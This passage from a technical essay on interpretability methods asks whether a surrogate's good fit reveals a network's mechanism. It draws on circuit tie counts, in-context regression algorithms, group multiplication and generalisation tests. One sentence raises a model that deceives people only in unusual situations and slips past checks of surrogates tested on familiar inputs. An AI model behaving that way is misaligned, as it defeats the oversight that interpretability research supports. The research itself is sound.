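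That is approximate truth only on average over the queries. The behaviour of most interest can still lie in the small remaining error, as it did with Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for medical costs. The truth is also only about the function. Shmueli's example is Ptolemaic astronomy. Navigators used it until recently because it predicts positions in the sky well, though astronomers had long since rejected its account of which bodies move around which.

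## Different mechanisms that fit equally well

Premise 3 is that no incompatible structure fits as well as the favoured one. To set aside the problems of small samples, suppose the investigator can run unlimited queries and has fitted every surrogate as well as its form allows. If one structure then predicts the network almost perfectly, how much does this reveal about the mechanism?

The psychologists Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit tells us very little about a theory until we also know how much the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out what it could not fit, and how likely other outcomes were. They were writing about psychological theories with adjustable parameters, and they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

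The four-query test of additivity, applied to two words in a review, measures the interaction between them. An additive surrogate always gives an interaction of zero, while a surrogate with a pair term can match any value. Suppose the investigator accepts an additive fit as good when the measured interaction is within 0.2 of zero. If interactions in non-additive networks are spread evenly between −4 and 4, only 5% of those networks would pass, so a good additive fit multiplies the odds of additivity by 20. If most word pairs interact so weakly that 80% would pass anyway, the same fit multiplies the odds by only 1.25. A good fit from the pair surrogate is no evidence about the network's mechanism, because that surrogate would fit any result of the test.

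The problem is worse when a network has learned its task well, because every method that solves the task correctly will match the network's outputs, whichever method the network uses.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why incompatible explanations can fit equally well. One is underspecification, where the evidence is not enough to choose between the explanations, although the network may work in only one way. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, so several explanations fit because each describes one of them.

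In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately produced underspecification. They trained several models at once on the same data, with a penalty that pushed the models to be sensitive to different features of the input. On questions about photographs, three models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the picture. An investigator who saw only those answers could not tell which model had produced them, though the models can give different answers on unfamiliar images.

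The remedies differ too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing underspecification by narrowing the class of explanations, and overdetermination by asking richer questions about the network. Narrowing the class gives a unique answer, but partly by assumption. If an investigator excludes pair terms in advance, the additive surrogate is chosen without being compared with surrogates that include them. Asking richer questions is safer in both cases, when possible.

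### A network with two pathways

In the paper's example, the input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. Each candidate explanation is a circuit, which here means a subset of the internal units that supposedly compute Y. A circuit's prediction is the value of Y when the units outside the circuit are fixed at 0.

| | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
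|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 0 | 1 | X | X |
| Circuit with B only | X | X | X | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits predict the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units but leaves A and B tied. No general preference can break this tie, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

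Setting one unit at a time distinguishes the circuits. With A at 0, the A-only circuit predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs X because B takes over. With A at 1, the B-only circuit predicts X, but the network outputs 1. Only the circuit with both units predicts the network's output correctly in every column. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention because 1 is the value A takes on the other input.

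The same network also shows underspecification. A and B always agree on ordinary inputs, so a recording of activations and outputs contains no cases where they differ. Four rules fit the recording equally well: "A or B", "A and B", "copy A" and "copy B". The interventions also show that the rule is "A or B", since the output is 1 when either unit alone is 1.

If some explanation in the class answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but never enlarge it. We knew which queries to add in this example, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts.

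### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such ties in trained networks by exhaustive search. They trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute logic gates, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search tried sub-networks one by one and kept those that reproduced the behaviour perfectly with the rest of the network removed. It then labelled each neuron in those sub-networks with any logic gate consistent with its activations. The algorithm-first search began with a logical formula for the task and looked for neurons that could represent the formula's intermediate values, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

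In one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines them with AND, while the other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then combines them with OR. Both formulas matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

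As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians leave out networks in which a search found no explanation, and the circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the denser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the counts but did not remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

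These totals overstate the number of real rival explanations. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Their list of all 24 interpretations of one of these circuits shows how such numbers can arise. One neuron counts as "not both" if the investigator sets the threshold between 0 and 1 at an activation of about 0, and as "neither" if the threshold is 0.32. The neuron's activation evidently falls with each additional input that is 1. Either label loses some of this information, so part of the ambiguity comes from forcing a graded quantity into a yes-or-no gate. A class of explanations that allowed graded quantities might have fewer ties of this kind, although it would introduce others.

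The algorithm-first results for that network are also less varied than they look. Four of 56 formulas for XOR matched, in 12 placements. Two of the four differ only in that some values are negated, and they are placed on the same neurons. All 12 placements use the same neuron for "A and B" (or its negation) and one or both of two other neurons for "A or B" (or its negation). They all describe the same basic mechanism in a network that has a spare copy of one intermediate value, a case of overdetermination.

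The two formulas in the first XOR network use different intermediate quantities, "A or B" and "A but not B", and no relabelling turns one into the other. So even after we discount the duplicates, incompatible accounts of one network can pass the same strict test.

### Which algorithm solves regression in context?

In larger networks nobody can list every explanation, so researchers compare the few they have thought of. One such comparison concerns in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. In the most closely studied version, the input contains pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The weights differ between sequences, and the network must predict y for a new x.

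Several textbook methods solve this problem. Least squares computes the weights that fit the examples best, or the smallest such weights if there is a tie. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent starts from zero and repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, which lets them take much better steps.

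Transformers can in principle run all of these algorithms. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down parameters that make one simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives a construction for ridge regression to any desired precision. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k iterations of Newton's method, a second-order algorithm. These results therefore don't establish which algorithm a trained transformer uses.

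#### Matching the outputs

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of trained transformers with those of these methods. On inputs with eight entries, a 16-layer transformer matched least squares closely and matched nearest-neighbour methods and single gradient steps much less well. The best match depended on depth. For a one-layer network it was one gradient step, though still not a close match. For two to four layers it was ridge regression, and for eight or more it was least squares.

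The tests deliberately included sequences with fewer than eight examples, where many sets of weights fit perfectly and different methods can give different answers. The network still arrived at the smallest weights, as least squares does. But gradient descent and Newton's method also reach the smallest weights if they start from zero and run long enough, so this result shows which solution the network reaches but not how it computes it.

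When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples, the network matched ridge regression with a penalty that rose with the noise. The training data used normally distributed weights and noise, and for such data ridge regression with exactly that penalty gives the lowest possible expected error. Any network that trained well had to approach it, whatever its internal steps, so the match is weak evidence for the ridge hypothesis when judged by Roberts and Pashler's question about other outcomes. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons don't identify the algorithm, and they also looked for two intermediate quantities inside the network. They expected both gradient descent and ridge regression to produce these quantities, so finding them doesn't show which algorithm the network uses either.

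#### Looking at the parameters

von Oswald and colleagues likewise warn that models with similar predictions could be running different algorithms. They therefore compared the trained parameters with their construction. For a single layer, after correcting for a difference of scale that has no effect on the output, the trained parameters were nearly the ones they had written down. A network with parameters halfway between the two sets performed just as well. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent on inputs from outside the training range and when they applied it repeatedly.

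This is strong evidence, partly because the network is so limited that it could implement few incompatible mechanisms. It has only one layer, which lacks the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into weights.

The case is weaker for deeper networks, which did better than plain gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues used a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for curvature. With five layers, this variant had ten additional tuned parameters and matched the network almost perfectly, but their simple way of aligning its parameters with the network's no longer worked. The claim about five layers therefore relies much more on fit than the claim about one layer does.

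#### Matching the rate of progress

Fu and colleagues measured how quickly the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with the standard softmax improved from layer to layer. They retrained the final readout at each layer to get a prediction from it, then found the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps that best matched that prediction. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, with some layers equivalent to hundreds of steps.

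The rate matters more here than the closeness of the match, and a little algebra shows why. Let S be the matrix XᵀX, where X holds the example inputs, and consider a direction in which S multiplies lengths by s. The version of Newton's method that Fu and colleagues used begins with a fraction 1 − αs² of the error remaining in that direction, where α is a constant, and squares the fraction at each iteration. After k iterations the fraction is

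(1 − αs²) raised to the power 2ᵏ.

If gradient descent starts from zero and multiplies each gradient by αS, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αs², so 2ᵏ steps give exactly the same predictions as k Newton iterations. The two hypotheses therefore fit any single layer equally well. They differ in how much work a layer must do, because three more Newton iterations correspond to eight times as many of these gradient steps in total. The argument against gradient descent therefore also depends on the premise that one layer cannot carry out so many separate steps, which is very plausible but is not a result about fit.

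Fu and colleagues strengthened the case with data whose inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations. But BFGS, another second-order method, had the same linear relation to the layers as Newton's method. They therefore claim only that the transformer approximately implements some second-order method. They also report that other researchers later found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method.

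The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. The gradient-descent evidence is strongest for one simplified layer, while the second-order evidence comes from a standard 12-layer transformer, so the two explanations can both be right about their own networks. For deeper networks, both sides ended up with a method that corrects for curvature, and they still disagree partly over what to call it. Comparing fit ruled out families of methods, such as plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but could not distinguish between methods within a family.

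#### Mixtures of strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied when a network memorises its training tasks and when it learns to handle new ones, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on a limited set of tasks of one kind, such as regressions with a fixed list of possible weights, and compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor uses only the tasks on the list and relies most on those that agree with the examples. The generalising predictor allows for every task that could have been on the list, and for regression it amounts to ridge regression.

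Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the network's output as a weighted average of two predictors, one that generalises and one that memorises. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it does on the training data and how complex it is. With three free parameters and no access to the network's own parameters, the model predicted outputs almost perfectly across different numbers of tasks and lengths of training, including combinations they had not used for fitting. It also predicted that the time before a network switches from generalising to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and they confirmed this.

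Roberts and Pashler's questions have good answers here. With three parameters, the model could not fit just any pattern across so many conditions, and it made a prediction that could have failed. It explains which function the network computes and why training favours that function, but it does not identify the mechanism, because two separate circuits whose outputs are added together would give the same weighted average as a single circuit that computes the blend directly.

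In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show for a closely related task that knowing what function a network computes does not establish how it computes it. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, and matched the outputs to four ideal predictors. They then traced the circuits by replacing the signal between two components with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed. Networks that generalised used an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them. Networks that memorised used a different circuit that pools the sequence into a summary of the process that generated it, then uses that summary to recall the right probabilities.

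Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the pooling circuit and found that, with a suitable architecture, it can generalise optimally, like an induction head. An output that matches the ideal generalising predictor therefore doesn't establish that the network has an induction head. They could tell which circuit their trained networks used from the attention patterns, which differ between the two.

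### Representations or cosets?

A second dispute concerns networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, a set with a multiplication rule that obeys certain laws. A standard example is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five items. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output ab, the result of applying b and then a. A network that has learned the task gets all 14,400 pairs right, and so does every correct account of group multiplication, so agreement on the answers can't show which account describes the network's mechanism.

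Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an explanation from representation theory, which studies how matrices can stand in for group elements. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

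where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The score is highest when c = ab. They supported this with the pattern of the network's output scores, with the structure of its parameters, and with ablations, which remove parts of the network to see what breaks.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks with one hidden layer on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup divides a group into equal-sized blocks called cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that move item 1 to place 3. They concluded that the neurons respond to the cosets containing a and b, and that the network combines this information to narrow down the answer. They too examined the network's internals and tested their account by intervening on them.

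An example shows why the two accounts are hard to separate. Let ρ(a) be the five-by-five matrix with a 1 in row k and column j if a moves item j to place k, and 0 elsewhere. The score for c is then the number of items that c and ab move to the same place, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

A coset version has one detector for every choice of i, j and k. The detector fires if b moves i to j and a moves j to k, and it then adds one to the score of every c that moves i to k. Exactly five detectors fire for each pair (a, b), and the score of c is again the number of items that c and ab move to the same place, so the two versions give every answer the same score. Each detector is one term in the matrix multiplication, so here the two versions are arguably a single mechanism in two notations, and premise 3 would not count them as rivals.

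The mechanisms differ when a representation's matrix entries don't mark out cosets as clearly, or when single neurons respond to mixtures of entries. Telling them apart then requires looking at what the neurons respond to, and the output scores may not help.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tried to unify the two accounts. They found structure that both had missed, including an approximate symmetry in which multiplying an input by a group element shifts the output scores to match. They tested an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its parameters, instead of measuring how well the explanation fits. The proof takes less computation than checking every pair of inputs. If an explanation leaves out something the network relies on, the proof has to allow for the worst case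 and the bound becomes useless.

On S₅, their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, about three times faster than checking every pair. They couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone, so the test could distinguish explanations that agreed on every answer. This result favours their explanation as the more complete one, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were false, because a true description can omit details that a proof needs. More than half of the networks also lacked so strong a guarantee.

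### Should simplicity decide?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. This is sometimes more than a matter of taste, because a simple structure usually excludes more outcomes, which makes its fit stronger evidence. In the earlier example, the fit supported the additive surrogate by a factor of 20 because 95% of the alternatives would have failed the test. The pair surrogate contains the additive one as a special case and could not have failed, so the ordinary rules of probability favor the additive surrogate.

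Simplicity is also a reason to leave out parts of an explanation that do nothing. One of the formulas that Méloux and colleagues matched to their XOR network computes XOR and then checks that at least one input is 1, which is already guaranteed whenever XOR is 1. If removing the part of the network that corresponds to this check changes nothing under any intervention, there is no reason to keep the check in the explanation.

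When behaviour is overdetermined, though, an investigator who prefers simpler explanations can choose a false one. In the two-pathway network, they would reject the circuit with both units, the only one that survives the interventions, and choose one that wrongly predicts that the network will fail without A. Redundant parts look idle as long as the others are working, so an investigator should look for backup pathways before removing anything for simplicity.

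Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. Multiplication in S₅ is simple to describe by tracking where each item goes, and this description leads naturally to cosets. A mathematician who wants one formula for every finite group will find representations simpler. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the sparsest circuit, but questioned whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation.

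If training tends to produce simple mechanisms, a simple explanation is more likely to be true of a trained network. The model of Wurgaft and colleagues assumes this bias, and the model's success is some evidence that the bias exists. But the bias would favour mechanisms that are easy for the network to learn and store, and these may differ from the ones that are easy for a person to describe. A lower training error can also outweigh the bias. With an intermediate number of tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks first learned the general method and then, with more training, replaced it with memorised tasks.

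Simplicity is therefore most useful as a starting assumption, and as a way to choose among explanations that have passed the most discriminating tests available. When several explanations still fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Before any interventions on the two-pathway network, it would be true to report that A alone is enough and so is B, but naming either one as the mechanism would be a guess.

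## Whether the fit holds on new inputs

Competing surrogates that fit the target network equally well on familiar inputs may behave differently on others. Premise 4 therefore concerns whether a surrogate still matches the network on different kinds of input. Ordinary held-out data doesn't test this, because its cases are new to the surrogate but come from the same distribution as the cases used for fitting.

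### What ordinary held-out data leaves open

One account of the film-review network has a detector for "not bad", and the other has a "not" that multiplies the next word. Suppose they give different scores to only one review in 10,000, because reviewers rarely write phrases like "not awful". A held-out set of 1,000 reviews then has a 90% chance of containing no such review. A much larger set will contain some, but they hardly affect the average error. The accounts differ by 5.25 points on "not awful", which adds less than 0.003 to the mean squared error of whichever account is wrong.

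Formal guarantees have the same limit. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the activations at one layer of a language model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They use the altered model's performance on held-out text to derive an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss. The bound's allowance for sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of text samples. But the proof requires independent samples from a single distribution, and the bound applies only to that distribution, however large N is.

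Trained networks do split in this way. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could get every answer right by checking the nesting or by counting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis but improper nesting, such as ")(". Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings and others rejected nearly all. A surrogate that counts parentheses would have matched all 270 networks almost perfectly on the ordinary held-out strings.

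A few one-layer networks followed a third rule on the new strings, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They must have followed a different rule on familiar strings, because this one accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

### Simplified transformers on nested brackets

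Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) test premise 4 most directly, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In the trained networks, the first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to find the most recent opening bracket at the right depth.

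An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token it can attend to, and gives more attention to closer matches. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to simplify the second layer's keys and queries in two ways. One was singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that capture most of the variation in the vectors. They kept only the first few directions. The other was clustering, which replaced each vector with the centre of its group. They also tried one-hot attention, which needs no data and gives all the attention to the highest-scoring token. Each time, they ran the network with the simplified part in place, so the result was a surrogate that made its own predictions.

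| Test strings | Accuracy of the original network | Agreement with simplified keys and queries | Agreement with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training, with different bracket types | perfect | nearly 100%, even with four dimensions | close |
| Unseen structures, no deeper than in training | nearly perfect | considerably lower | close |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | lower | lower |

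On deeply nested strings, the simplifications failed in opposite directions. The surrogate with eight dimensions did worse than the network, especially at depths 11 and 12, where the network still often found the right bracket. The leading directions captured whether a depth was odd or even, but blurred the differences between individual depths. Odd or even was enough for easy strings, because the depths of a closing bracket and its partner are always both odd or both even.

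One-hot attention did slightly better than the network. On deep strings, the network sometimes gave the most attention to the correct bracket and still answered wrongly, because it also attended to other brackets. Suppose it gives 0.4 of its attention to the correct round bracket and 0.2 to each of three square ones. The square brackets together get 0.6, which outweighs the round one, but one-hot attention ignores them and gets the answer right. An investigator who trusted this surrogate would expect the network to handle deep nesting better than it does.

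The result on unseen structures is weaker evidence against ordinary held-out tests than it looks, because an ordinary held-out test would have caught the same failure. About 35 million structures are possible with 32 brackets, so a fairly long random string almost always has a structure that was not in the training data. The strings with familiar structures were therefore short, with at most 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with unseen structures. The deeper strings do differ in kind from the training data, as do the unfamiliar programming languages in their next experiment.

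### Which predictions suffer most

Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers, with four heads in each layer, to predict the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of brackets. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's, using only cases the original got right. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was not visibly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

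The gap was larger for predictions that depend on a specific piece of earlier context, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name. It was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because nearby characters are usually enough to predict them. The gap was largest for a head that appears to be part of an induction head. When 16 of its 64 dimensions were kept, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Friedman and colleagues' explanation is that a network may represent a feature weakly even though it needs that feature for unusual cases. Singular value decomposition keeps whatever varies most, so it can discard such a feature with almost no effect on familiar inputs.

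Some new inputs test a surrogate only weakly. In a further experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The surrogates matched the networks equally well when "jump", which appeared only as an isolated word in the training data, was used in new combinations. This is probably because such networks represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs also covers it. The surrogates matched the networks slightly but consistently less well on sequences longer than those in training.

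### Larger models

Similar problems appear in models with billions of parameters. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted circuits from GPT-2 Small and from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They neutralised the rest of the model so that each circuit acted as a surrogate, then scored the circuit from 0 (no better than an empty circuit) to 1 (matching the full model). They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject but not the rule, and tested each variant's circuit on the others.

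Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One task was to say which object is in a given box. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though most people would call both the same task.

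Surrogates for activations can also fit worse on new inputs. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate one component's output. Both rely on a dictionary, a fixed list of directions learned from the training text. On a new kind of text, the activations vary most along different directions, which the dictionary may not cover well.

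Lim and colleagues realigned the dictionary using about 2,000 activations from the new text, then measured how much the model's output score fell when they removed the 32 most important features. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model on financial filings, the normalised drop increased from 0.83 to 1.65, so the realigned features accounted for much more of the model's behaviour. For an 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset of prompts that tend to elicit false answers, the drop increased only from 0.789 to 0.794, so either misalignment does little harm there or this method doesn't repair it.

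### When the network itself gets worse

Eshbaugh fits the best linear surrogate to a network's predictions and calls the surrogate's R² the network's linearity score. A network that had accurately learned the curve x·sin(x) scored about zero, as it should. The medical-cost network scored 0.92, even though its surrogate did not capture the network's advantage over a linear model.

Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house values using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested the network and its linear surrogate on the districts with lower and higher incomes. The table gives their root-mean-square errors against the actual house values.

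| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest tenth, the surrogate fitted the network about as well as it did in the middle, but the network had become much less accurate and the surrogate was now closer to the truth. Stable fidelity on new inputs therefore doesn't mean that either model can be trusted there. It also doesn't mean that the network is linear, since a score of 0.65 is a mediocre fit.

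The collapse in the lowest tenth may be partly due to how R² is calculated. R² divides the squared error by the variance of the network's predictions. That variance is probably smaller among poor districts than across the middle 80%, so the same absolute mismatch would give a lower R². Anyone comparing fidelity across ranges should report the absolute mismatch too.

### Predicting a failure in advance

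A surrogate gets much stronger support if it predicts a surprising mistake. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced how a small transformer trained on Python code decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In their account, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold.

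Using an average can cause errors that a true count wouldn't. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the network close the list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the network close it with one. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions, and the second held in the full network as well as in the extracted circuit. A surrogate that had only learned the right answers would have predicted neither error. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also made errors on long lists, which suggests that they use an average too, although other mechanisms could also get worse with length.

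Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied a larger model, with 8 billion parameters. They located internal variables that the model used to solve tasks on familiar prompts, then changed the prompts, for example by adding typos or switching language, and checked whether the same variables still led to the model's answer. In eight of ten altered settings, this check predicted whether the answer was correct better than any other method they tried, including the model's confidence. A mechanism found on familiar inputs can therefore be useful even where it breaks down, because the breakdown is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

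However, correct predictions about new inputs don't prove that an investigator has found the mechanism. In many of Li and colleagues' parenthesis networks, some heads gave different amounts of attention to positions that broke the nesting rule and positions that didn't. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. But when the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one common type of these heads followed the rule *more* often, so the attention pattern that predicted the rule had been hindering it in those networks.

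### Limiting the claim to a stated range

One could object that divergence on unusual inputs doesn't matter if the claim was never about them. The simple linear law for springs is useful even though it fails when a spring is stretched too far. Similarly, the four-dimensional surrogate might be a good account of how Friedman and colleagues' networks handle short strings.

The objection is right about what a claim has to cover, but a narrower claim doesn't necessarily need less evidence. Suppose the claim is only that a network counts parentheses on familiar strings. Checking nesting would give the same answers on those strings, so the investigator has to try other strings or look inside the network to tell which rule it uses. Evidence from other strings is fallible because a network may follow a different rule on them. The networks that looked only at the first parenthesis on new strings,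 for example, must have done something else on familiar ones. If a network departs from the counting rule on new strings, the narrow claim is therefore less likely but not refuted.

The investigator also has to define the range independently of the fit, because the claim that a surrogate holds wherever it fits well cannot fail. A range that seems natural to people is not always natural for the network, as the questions about boxes showed. Fitting the surrogate to a wider range of data can hide this problem. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from an equal mixture of additions and box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The joint circuit had combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from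 its good fit.

Investigators can also make a claim less detailed instead of narrowing its range. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing which parts of an explanation stay the same across conditions. If the components change but the algorithm doesn't, the claim should be about the algorithm.

How much a narrow range of inputs matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a surrogate and want to conclude that the target model is safe. A surrogate tested only on familiar inputs can't support that conclusion, because a model might deceive people only in unusual situations.

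### What a fair test must specify

The most useful new inputs are those on which the favoured surrogate and its best rivals predict different outputs. The investigator should define these inputs by a property, such as nesting deeper than 10, and also test a fresh sample of the familiar kind of input. Without that sample, an ordinary failure to generalise can look like an effect of the new inputs, as it did with the unseen bracket structures.

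Whoever fits the surrogate shouldn't choose the test inputs after seeing where it does well. They can fix its parameters first, then have someone else or an automatic search choose the inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) examines the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model, and argues for reporting these worst cases as well as the average. A long enough search will find some divergence in almost any surrogate, so researchers should also report how common the bad cases are.

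The investigator should decide in advance how much divergence would count against the hypothesis. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only when the drop in a circuit's score exceeded the variation they got by resampling the test prompts. A surrogate that becomes more accurate than the network has also diverged from it. The investigator should also compare the favoured surrogate with its rivals. If both agree with the network 99% of the time on the original inputs, and agreement on new inputs falls to 90% for the favoured surrogate and 60% for its rival, the hypothesis has gained support.

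A surrogate may clearly fail on new inputs because its fitted parameters are wrong, even if its structural constraint is right. For example, directions fitted to shallow brackets may omit what the network uses for deep ones. The investigator can check this by refitting a surrogate of the same form to a mixture of familiar and new inputs, then testing it on further inputs of both kinds. If one set of parameters now fits both, the original data were too narrow and the structure can be kept. If none does, despite plenty of data and successful optimisation, the structure is wrong for the wider range. Lim and colleagues' realignment doesn't show whether one set of parameters would fit both, because it produces a separate dictionary for each new kind of text.

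## Fitting internal activations

Chlenski and colleagues used one language model as a stand-in for another and found that agreement on predictions usually overstated agreement on what drove them. In 360 of 385 comparisons across several benchmarks, the models agreed more on the answers than on the effects of deleting part of the input. The researchers also compared internal processing in five models whose internals were accessible.

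Each model's confidence in "yes" over "no" is the product of its final activation vector z with a fixed direction v. If deleting a sentence shifts z by Δz, the confidence shifts by

Δz · v = |Δz| |v| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the shift and v. On the yes-or-no questions, the median squared correlation between two models was 0.84 for the length of the shift and only 0.20 for the cosine. The models therefore agreed on how much a deletion disturbed the final state, but much less on how far it pushed that state towards either answer. Their attention patterns agreed even more closely, at 0.90, yet predicted almost nothing about which deletions changed the answer.

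Some cases are more useful than the averages suggest. On questions where one sentence strongly supported the answer of an open 14-billion-parameter model, that model picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% expected by chance. On the other questions, the open model did so 47% of the time.

An investigator can also fit a surrogate directly to the target network's activations, instead of using a ready-made model. This is a harder test than fitting outputs, because the surrogate may have to match hundreds of numbers for each input instead of one. A fit to activations is evidence about a mechanism's intermediate quantities, but only indirect evidence about how those quantities depend on each other.

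### Tensor product decomposition

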